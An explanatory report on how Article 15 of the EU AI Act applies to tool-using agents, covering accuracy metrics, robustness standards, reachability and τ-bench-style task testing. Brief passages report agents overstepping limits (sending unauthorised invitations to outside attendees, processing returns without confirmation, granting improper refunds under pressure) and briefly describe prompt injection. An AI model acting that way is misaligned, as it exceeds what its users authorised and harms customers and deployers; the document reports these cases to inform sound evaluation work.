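# Evaluating the accuracy and robustness of tool-using AI agents under regulation

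## What Article 15 requires and what a tool-using agent is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It follows the method of European product safety law, in which a company that wants to sell a system has to show that it meets certain requirements, and it sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks. The Act bans a few uses outright and places the heaviest requirements on the permitted systems it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Article 15, one of the requirements for high-risk systems, covers how often a system gets things right, how it copes when something goes wrong around it, and how well it withstands attack.

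The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents came into wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that the concepts in Article 15 suit systems whose tasks are easy to specify and check, such as a credit-scoring model under fixed conditions. The model produces one score for each application, and a tester can compare that score with what the borrower later did. A tool-using agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reacting to what they return. It may read a dozen files, send a message and move money before it finishes, and it may do the same job differently the next day. The law leaves largely open how to measure the accuracy and robustness of such a system, and how an assessor could tell whether the result is good enough.

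### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under the general duty in paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, providers must build a high-risk system so that it reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintains that level throughout its lifecycle. None of the article's five paragraphs, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a percentage, a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests.

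A provider has to turn to recital 74 for help with what "appropriate" means. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; they guide interpretation but impose no duties. According to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. So the same failure rate can be acceptable in one product and not in another. A one-in-twenty failure rate in an agent that books interview rooms means somebody sometimes has to find another room, but the same rate in an agent that rejects job applicants means some people lose jobs they should have had a chance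 at.

The recital does not explain "state of the art", and the phrase could help or hurt providers of agents. A provider whose product fails far more often than its competitors' will struggle to defend it. Matching the best available agents may also be insufficient if they still fail often at a task and the purpose demands more, because the recital joins the conditions of purpose and state of the art with "and". No court has ruled on this reading.

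Paragraph 1 also requires a system to perform "consistently" over time, so one that performs well at launch should still perform well a year later. Agents raise a second kind of consistency: how similar the results are when the same agent attempts the same task twice on the same day. Paragraph 1 does not clearly rule out an agent whose average performance stays steady for years but that handles identical requests differently.

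Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not providers, to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with benchmarking authorities and authorities on metrology (the science of measurement). It does not make any particular benchmark compulsory. Recital 74 compares this work to the EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments, which exist so that buyers can trust the reading on a scale. The comparison fails for agents because an inspector can check a shop scale with a reference weight but has no such reference object for an agent.

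Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Recital 74 urges providers to do this clearly, "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". The provider chooses the metrics, which must be "relevant". That choice is fairly narrow for a spam filter but wide open for an agent, and Gardhouse and her co-authors doubt that accuracy is even the right concept for many of the tasks agents perform.

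Paragraph 4 covers robustness, and its wording is stronger. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This description fits agents well, since every database and payment service they rely on can time out or return bad data. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. For systems that keep learning after release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operations.

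It is unclear whether the rule on feedback loops covers agents with a memory. An agent might write notes into a customer's file and read them again a month later. A mistaken note ("customer has a history of false claims") can then affect every later decision about that customer. This is the risk paragraph 4 describes, although a lawyer could argue that the system does not "continue to learn" because the underlying model has not changed.

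Paragraph 5 covers attacks. It requires a system to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weak points to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. It names several kinds of attack: tampering with the training data or pre-trained components, crafting inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, extracting confidential information, and exploiting flaws in the model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. The paragraph does not name this attack, but its general wording covers it, and the item on crafted inputs probably does too.

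Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If such a system meets the conditions in that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. An amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, repeats the rule in the AI Act itself to make it more visible.

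### One agent, one refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

The agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the customer's message, a set of instructions (such as the shop's refund policy, with a limit of €100 per refund) and a list of the tools it may use. A language model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request to look up the order, and the scaffold sends that request to the order database. Each request by the agent to outside software is called a tool call. The database returns the record, which shows that a €42 kettle was delivered eight days ago. The scaffold passes the record to the model, which determines that the policy allows a refund. A second tool call goes to the payment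 service, which returns €42 to the customer's card and sends back a confirmation. A third tool call sends the customer an email, and the agent stops.

One complete attempt like this is called a run. The full record of the agent's steps during a run is called its trajectory. In this example, the trajectory consists of the three tool calls with their exact contents, whatever each tool returned, and any text the model produced.

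*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five characteristics of agents, and the refund example shows all of them. The agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks. It calls outside tools, which Nannini and his co-authors consider the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It carries out the intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It changes something in the outside world, in this case a bank balance. It also adjusts to the results it gets. If the database had shown a delivery date eight months ago, the agent should have taken different steps.

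Even this small job is awkward to test. The email can read well while the refund is wrong, because the agent refunded the wrong order, paid twice after a slow response, or reported a payment that the payment service had refused. A tester who grades only the final message will miss these errors, so the tester must also check the payment records. After the first run the order has already been refunded, so someone has to restore the database before repeating the test. In the second run the model may ask for a photograph of the lid first, which is a different trajectory and may also be a good one.

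It is also unclear which accuracy figure a provider should declare under paragraph 3. If an agent gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent across steps, and any mistake spoils the result, then it completes about 77% of its runs correctly (0.95⁵). A provider could report either figure as accuracy in the instructions, but the customer cares about the 77%.

Both figures would apply to the whole agent, not to the language model inside it. If the shop rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or switches to another model, the earlier results are from a different system.

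### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, acknowledges that people use the term inconsistently but considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, though it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The main definition, in Article 3(1), describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues go through this definition clause by clause and conclude that agents satisfy every element. The Digital Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act without defining them, in an annex of technology codes for the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems.

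Most agents run on a general-purpose model, often one that another company built. The Act regulates the model and the agent under separate chapters. Article 15 is one of the rules for systems, such as the agent, so good test results for the model alone cannot show that the agent complies.

Article 15 applies to an agent only if the agent is a high-risk AI system. A system is high-risk if it falls into either of two categories. The first is products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act (the law on medical devices, for example), provided the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

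On this test, the refund agent is normally not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents under data protection law and the Act's transparency rules, and consider them high-risk only if they play a part in credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. The two agents may be almost identical technically, but they differ in their domain, the actions they take and the people whose rights are at stake.

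The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, provide more detail. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still lists the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. In *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the compliance firm Secure Privacy expects adoption by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

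The draft matters most for agents that can do almost anything. A company might sell an office agent that handles email, spreadsheets and web browsing, and prohibit its use for hiring in the terms of service. Under the draft, the agent would still count as high-risk if the company's sales material shows it sorting CVs. If the material presents the agent as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues had described this point as unsettled, and they welcome the clarification.

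Under the draft, the European Commission would classify linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. An agent that only schedules interviews might be exempt, but not if it also ranks the candidates.

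### Who carries the duty, and from when

The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. Article 15 is the provider's responsibility. The two roles are usually easy to tell apart with ordinary software, but less so with agents, because a deployer can assemble one from general-purpose parts. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), warns that an organisation which creates an agent to sift CVs can become a provider, even if it did none of the original development. An employer's HR department could therefore have to test and declare the accuracy of an agent it may not think of as a product.

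Such a new provider needs information from the company that made the original system. The Digital Omnibus requires that company to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a warning would have all of a provider's duties but no right to this help. A separate rule may still help the employer, because it obliges providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. But suppliers' documents may not cover every risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the maker of a model cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has combined it with particular tools in a particular setting.

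None of these duties is in force yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months may not stay exempt for long, although the Act does not specify whether a new model is a significant design change.

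There are therefore no enforcement decisions under Article 15 to learn from, and the evidence has to come from benchmarks, attack tests, failures in use and government trials. This evidence bears on three questions. How much of the testing practice developed for classifiers still works for agents? What should a provider measure and declare where it does not? Who decides whether the result is good enough: the provider, an outside assessor, a regulator, or in practice the people who write the standards?

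## A text classifier and the assumptions behind its metrics

A text classifier reads a document and puts it into one of a fixed set of categories. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses one as an example in its guides to accuracy and robustness for providers of high-risk systems. The example classifier reads reports people make to the police and estimates whether each one is true or false. The guides are not binding, and AESIA plans to revise them as the European standards develop, but they apply Article 15 to a concrete system step by step.

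In AESIA's example, the provider collects reports in Spanish from the whole country, removes personal details and randomly divides the reports into sets for training, validation and testing. The developers use a code calculated from each text to check that no report is in two sets, because a system tested on reports already used to develop it would score too well. The main risk AESIA identifies is that the system marks a true report as false and the police then fail to properly treat the person who made it.

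### The confusion matrix

Testers usually start with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's answers with the correct ones. AESIA gives no figures, so the table below uses invented ones for 1,000 reports, of which 100 are false. It calls true reports "genuine" and false ones "fabricated" to avoid repeating "true" and "false".

| System A (invented figures) | Marked as fabricated | Marked as genuine |
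|---|---|---|
| 100 fabricated reports | 80 | 20 |
| 900 genuine reports | 20 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which here is (80 + 880) / 1,000, or 96%. Precision is the share of reports marked as fabricated that really are, which is 80 / 100, or 80%. Recall is the share of fabricated reports that the system finds, which is also 80 / 100, or 80%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number, 2PR / (P + R), which is also 80%.

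A program that marked every report as genuine would be right 90% of the time and would never catch a fabricated one, so an accuracy of 96% is less impressive than it sounds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives the real example of an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well.

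Now suppose a second system makes the same number of mistakes on the same 1,000 reports.

| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reports caught | 80 | 62 |
| Fabricated reports missed | 20 | 38 |
| Genuine reports marked as fabricated | 20 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 80% | 97% |
| Recall | 80% | 62% |
| F1 | 80% | 76% |

Both systems make 40 errors. System A casts doubt on 20 people who told the truth, and System B on two. System B lets more fabricated reports through, which wastes police time. System B is the safer choice given the risk that worries AESIA, but System A has the higher F1 score because F1 weights both kinds of error equally.

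AESIA's provider chooses a different main metric, the area under the ROC curve. The classifier gives each report a score, and this metric is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated report scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But the metric does not depend on the cut-off, the score above which a report counts as fabricated. Systems A and B could be the same model with different cut-offs. They would then have the same area under the curve, and a police force that knew only this figure could not tell which of the two it had bought. AESIA's provider also publishes the confusion matrix, and AESIA asks providers to explain why they chose a particular cut-off. A provider that declared only the area under the curve in its instructions for use would omit what matters most to the people who make the reports.

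### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe four choices behind any accuracy figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that also determines whose losses count and how much. A provider could, for example, treat one kind of error as ten times as bad as another. This assumes that the two harms can be measured on one scale, which the authors note is ethically controversial when one harm is a patient's death and the other is a less efficient health service. The same doubt applies to comparing the harm to a victim whom the police turn away with an afternoon of wasted police work.

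The mix of test cases alone can change a result considerably, even though measurement looks like the most technical of the four. System A wrongly marks 20 of 900 genuine reports, or 2.2%. On a test set with 500 fabricated and 500 genuine reports, the same error rates would produce 400 correct marks and about 11 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 80% to 97% without any change to the system. AESIA's provider makes a similar choice by taking an equal share of reports from each territory, so that the populous ones do not dominate. This protects people in small territories, but the score no longer describes the average report, which is more likely to come from a big city.

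To decide what score is good enough, a provider can compare its system with people who do the same job, but then it has to choose between the average person and the best one. The score needed also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologist check-ups should outperform dermatologists, whereas one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level.

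They also point out that "accuracy" in Article 15 has a wider meaning than the statistic of that name. In its request for European standards, the European Commission uses the word for a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. This meaning suits an agent well enough, but the established ways of measuring accuracy present difficulties.

The main international document on classification metrics is ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* describes it as a broad overview. AESIA draws on it for rules of fair comparison, such as testing two models on the same data, prepared in the same way. A planned replacement adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping items without preset labels) and recommendation, but not carrying out a task in several steps.

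### Changing one word in twenty

A classifier can do well on its test set and still change its answer because of a small detail. In its guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) is concerned that a single keyword could put a report in the wrong category. To check for this, the provider in its example selects equal numbers of true and false reports and randomly changes 5% of the words in a copy of each, using a broad Spanish vocabulary. The provider then checks whether the system gives each copy the same label as the original. The example sets no limit on how many labels may change.

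This test takes little work because nobody has to label the copies, but it assumes that the changes should make no difference. The test changes ten words in a 200-word report, and if one of them is "not" or the name of the stolen item, a careful human reader might change their mind too. Random replacements also differ from the variations in reports at a police station, such as typing errors, regional expressions and clumsy translations.

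AESIA takes its main robustness terms from part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which distinguishes local from global robustness. Local robustness concerns small changes around one known example. If a system correctly recognises a car in a photograph, for instance, it should still do so when someone rotates the photograph by up to 5 degrees. That result applies only to that photograph, whereas global robustness is a guarantee for every possible input.

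AESIA's word test is local, and it covers very few of the possible changes to even a single report. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten words from a 200-word report, so with 10,000 possible replacements for each word, the report has about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible altered copies. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness, but its word test gives them no way to verify global robustness. Global guarantees are easier to define when every input has a physical meaning and a valid range, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, but the words in a witness statement have no such range.

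AESIA adds a second check, in which the provider builds a function from the frequency of certain words in true and false reports and compares its results with the classifier's. AESIA calls this a formal method, but that label seems too strong. In ISO/IEC 24029-2, a formal method tests a mathematically defined requirement and yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Agreement between the function and the classifier does not prove that the classifier meets such a requirement. It could even be a bad sign, since the provider is trying to make sure that keywords do not decide the outcome.

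The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks, the technology behind most modern classifiers and all large language models. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers formal methods and defines four properties. Stability is how far the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much it varies. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, and reachability concerns systems that act over several steps. AESIA treats its word test as a test of sensitivity, although ISO/IEC recommends stability for classification.

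Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), which covers statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. Under the draft, a tester can measure performance under normal and abnormal conditions and report the drop, or count how many individual tests the system fails. Either way, the tester has to set the acceptable limit beforehand, based on the task and the context. For example, if System A's recall fell from 80% to 74% on reports full of typing errors, it would exceed a limit of five percentage points and fail.

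A robustness score therefore means little until the tester has specified what should stay stable and under which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these two parts "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". It compares two studies of similar systems for detecting disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American ones. Both teams measured the area under the ROC curve before and after the change. A good result in one study would be almost no evidence of how the other system handles its own weak point, so Tamponi and colleagues want specific standards for each field in addition to the general ones.

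AESIA's word test measures how robust a label is to random word changes. It does not measure how the system would handle a new type of insurance fraud. For an agent, there are more things that may need to stay stable and more kinds of change to test. A provider may want the agent's costs, number of payments or refusal to open certain files to stay stable, as well as the final result. The changes can come from a slow database or a redesigned website as well as from the wording of a request.

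### Six assumptions

The measures described so far depend on assumptions that people who test classifiers seldom need to state. The table compares how these assumptions apply to the police-report system and to a tool-using agent such as the one that handled the kettle refund.

| Assumption | Police-report classifier | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| One output per input | Each report gets one label. | One request leads to a chain of tool calls, messages and changed records. |
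| A known right answer | Investigators have established whether the report was true. | Different trajectories may be equally good, and some tasks have no agreed result. |
| Independent test items | The label on one report has no effect on the next. | Each step depends on the steps before it. |
| Repeatable behaviour | The same text gets the same label every time. | The same request can lead to different actions in each run. |
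| Errors of a few known kinds | The system can make only two kinds of mistake. | The agent can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. |
| A system that does not change what it is measured on | The report stays as it was. | The agent alters orders, balances and files as it works. |

Some of these failed assumptions are easier to deal with than others. A tester can handle variable behaviour by running each task many times, restoring the database between runs, and reporting the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in every run. It is much harder to score a task with no agreed result, or to count errors that nobody has thought of.

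The police classifier does not fully meet all six assumptions either. In AESIA's example, police officers can record the real outcome when the system misjudges a report, and the provider uses these corrections in later training. But if officers drop a case because the system marked the report as fabricated, they may never find out that it was genuine. The most harmful errors are therefore the least likely to enter the records, and the system looks more accurate in use than it is. The sixth assumption can thus fail for a classifier once people act on its output, while for an agent it fails during the test itself.

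### Reachability

AESIA's robustness guide includes one property meant for agents, reachability, which it describes as the "multi-step accuracy" of a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and evaluates the effect. Reachability concerns whether the system can reach a defined set of states, which may be goals to achieve or failures to avoid. AESIA does not apply the property to the systems in its two examples, one for police reports and one that ranks employees for promotion, neither of which acts over several steps.

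The definition comes from ISO/IEC 24029-2, which also says that to check the property, a tester has to specify the starting states, the goal or failure states, and a model of the environment that describes how each action changes the state. The answer is yes or no if the environment always responds in the same way, and a probability if its responses are partly random. The standard's example is an aircraft collision avoidance system, where the failure states are collisions. A few numbers can describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the model of the environment comes from physics.

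The calculation is ordinary probability theory. Let V(s) be the probability that a run which has arrived at state s will end in failure. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 where the run has ended safely. For every other state,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to the new state s′. The formula covers every action the agent might take and every state that might result, and weights each combination by its probability.

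The numbers in this refund agent example are invented. In 2% of refunds, the payment service pays the customer but its confirmation never arrives. In 30% of those cases, the agent tries again without checking and pays twice. The probability of a double refund is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%, about six in every thousand refunds.

A tester rarely knows these numbers for a language-model agent. The state has to include the order database, the payment records and everything the model has read and written so far, because any of it can influence the next action. Two runs will hardly ever pass through the same state. The environment model has to cover customers, who can write anything, and outside services, whose faults the provider may not know. The probabilities for the model's actions are just as hard to obtain. Even a message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000,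 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions. Formal proof currently offers little help, because most language models are transformers, whose self-attention layers ISO/IEC considers the most challenging part to verify.

The practical alternative is to run the agent many times and count the failures. In the draft of part 3, however, ISO/IEC advises against using statistical methods on sequences unless the range of possible outputs is small enough, because samples can miss the sequences that lead to failure. In the refund example, where the true failure rate is 0.6%, a tester who runs the agent 100 times has a 55% chance (0.994¹⁰⁰) of seeing no double refund. On a strict reading of the standard, language-model agents are too complex for the proofs in part 2 and have too many possible outputs for the sampling in part 3.

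A provider can narrow this gap by looking at tool calls instead of text. Thousands of differently worded messages may lead to the same request to refund €42 on the same order, so the number of actions that matter is much smaller than the number of texts. The tester can also suppress the payment confirmation in every run to see the 30% error rate quickly. The best option is to program the payment service to reject a second refund on the same order. Engineers can verify this rule with ordinary software methods, and it holds whatever the model writes.

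This works only for failures that someone has defined. If the tester lists only double refunds and payments above €100 as failures, an agent that opens another customer's file before issuing a correct refund will still pass. Reachability can handle many steps and a changing environment, but it still relies on the classifier's assumption that the possible errors are known in advance.

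## A customer-service agent graded on completed tasks

An agent's task success rate, the share of runs that end in the required result, is the closest equivalent to a classifier's accuracy. Measuring it requires tasks whose results software can check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early set of such tasks, built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 50 tasks at a simulated airline and 115 at a simulated online shop. Sierra and others have since revised and extended the benchmark several times, and developers often quote new models' scores on it.

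### How a task works

In one airline task, a customer wants to take the same flights a day later than booked. The tester starts the run with a fresh copy of the airline's database. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

The agent receives the airline's written policy and a set of tools. Under the policy, for example, a customer can pay with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, and the airline compensates her for a delay only if she changes or cancels the booking. Some tools only read the database, for instance to look up a reservation. Others change it, for instance to rebook a flight, cancel a reservation or issue a certificate.

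Here the agent should look up the reservation, get the customer's agreement, and make one tool call that moves both flights and charges her gift card. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one produced by the reference solution, a list of correct actions written in advance. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a fact, such as a total price, and the software searches the agent's messages for it. The run passes if everything matches, whatever steps the agent took, and otherwise scores zero. An agent that moves only one of the two flights therefore scores the same as one that cancels the whole trip.

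### What the end state leaves out

Yao and colleagues call a passing grade "necessary but not sufficient" for good service. Their example is an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. If the customer did want the return, the database ends up correct and the run passes, even though the agent broke the shop's policy.

Some harm also happens outside the database. In one example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11 a.m., and the agent sends new invitations that nobody authorised to attendees from partner companies. A tester who checks only the meeting time will mark the task as done. Comparing the whole database, as τ-bench does, would reveal an unwanted change to another record but not a message to someone outside the system.

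A pass-or-fail grade also gives cheap and expensive failures the same score. The logs from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that tests agents on many benchmarks, include a run in which an agent put a customer's whole trip in business class when she had asked to keep the return flights in economy. In another run, the agent charged nothing for an extra bag that should have cost $50. Both runs score zero, as does a run in which the agent apologises and does nothing. The researchers later withdrew this agent's scores, according to the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, because its built-in examples included test tasks. That leak makes the scores unreliable, but the logs are still evidence that the agent made these expensive mistakes.

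Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers should therefore read the trajectories as well as the grades. One objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, so an unexpected shortcut that works is a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working when the tools change. A simpler reply, when a rule protects someone, is that the customer has a right to be asked before the shop acts on her order, even if she would have said yes.

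### Fifty steps at 99%

Errors compound further in runs longer than the earlier example of five steps at 95%. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete about 60% of its 50-step runs without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 90% of them without a mistake, it would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

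Runs of roughly this length are normal. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of where agents go wrong, uses 400 airline and retail runs averaging 29.3 steps and 86 programming runs averaging 119.7. At 99% per step, the formula gives a 74% chance of success for an airline or retail run of average length and 30% for a programming run of average length.

Real agents depart from this formula, partly because they can repair mistakes. If an agent mistypes a reservation number, the database returns an error and the agent can try again. If an agent corrects half of its mistakes in time, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 60% to 78%. But some mistakes are harder to repair than a failed lookup. An agent that cancels the wrong flight may not be able to get the seat back.

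Steps also differ in how much they matter. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted the steps that change the database separately from those that only read it, and compared each count with the reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Only 14–18% of steps change the database, or about five in a 29-step run. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all five changes succeed in 95% of runs, while all 29 steps succeed in 74%. Part of the difference between changes and lookups comes from the grading method, since an unnecessary lookup cannot alter the database and so cannot fail the run by itself. A lookup that the agent misreads can still lead to a wrong booking.

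Finally, errors are correlated. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, once a voice agent mishears a customer's name or email address, "everything downstream fails". Suppose an agent misidentifies the customer in one run out of 50, gets half the steps in that run wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, just as before, but it completes 98% of its runs instead of 60%. However, Cuadron and colleagues found that errors become more frequent as a conversation gets longer, so step accuracy measured in short runs can overstate accuracy in long ones.

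Different agents also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters if a provider uses one agent to check another. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents examined 2,737 warnings from a tool that scans software for security flaws and decided which were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Half of these shared errors came from one software project, but even without it the agents shared almost five times as many errors as expected.

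A provider therefore cannot calculate a task success rate from an accuracy per step. It has to test complete runs.

### Succeeding every time

An agent with an 80% success rate may always fail the same tasks, or it may fail every task some of the time. Yao and colleagues introduced a metric to distinguish these cases, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent runs of the same task. Programming tests often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That metric suits a programmer who can discard the bad attempts, but it suits customer service less well because a customer usually gets only one attempt.

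To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each of T tasks n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes c for each task:

pass^k = (1/T) · Σ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The sum is over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, a task's result is 56/252, or 22%.

Simply raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which here gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, produces estimates that are too high on average, because the fifth power exaggerates lucky scores. If a task's true success rate is 80%, the right answer is 33%. A tester who repeated the ten-run experiment on that task many times would average about 41% with the simple method and 33% with the formula.

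Two agents can each have a success rate of 80% but fail in different ways. Agent A always fails the same fifth of the tasks and completes the rest, while Agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing any given task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 80% | 64% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

The airline can plan around Agent A's failures. If the agent always fails on bookings with several passengers, the airline can send those customers to human staff and let the agent handle everyone else. This works only if the airline knows which requests fail and can recognise them in advance. It can't do the same with Agent B, because a request that worked yesterday may fail today. The airline has to check every result or accept that one in five will be wrong.

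If the task is to answer a question, the deployer can make Agent B more accurate by running it five times and taking the majority answer, which will be right 94% of the time if there are only two possible answers. This wouldn't help Agent A, which would repeat the same mistake each time. Nor does it work for actions such as issuing a refund, because each run could issue another one. Agent A's failures may also be worse in a high-risk system, for example if the fifth of cases it always fails are job applicants with foreign qualifications.

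In 2024, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a later, stricter Microsoft test, ThinkingBox, which checks the records an agent leaves behind and then whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. Agent B would do this about 1% of the time. An agent would need a success rate of 96.6% on a task to have an even chance.

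Two agents with the same pass^k can have different weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would see a difference that pass^5 does not show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into twelve metrics, and pass^k covers only one part of it.

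### Errors in the answer key

These figures all depend on the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, checked the τ-bench tasks against the simulated companies' own policies and listed corrections for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, a passenger complains about a delay but does not want to change or cancel her booking. The policy rules out compensation in this case, but the reference solution included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In a retail task, the reference solution exchanged an item for an identical one, which the shop forbids. Other tasks had several acceptable solutions, but the key included only one.

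Many of the simulated customers' instructions were also too vague, including 31 of the 50 for the airline. A customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", and the agent would pass only if it happened to pick the right one. A task like this makes an agent look inconsistent because of a flaw in the test.

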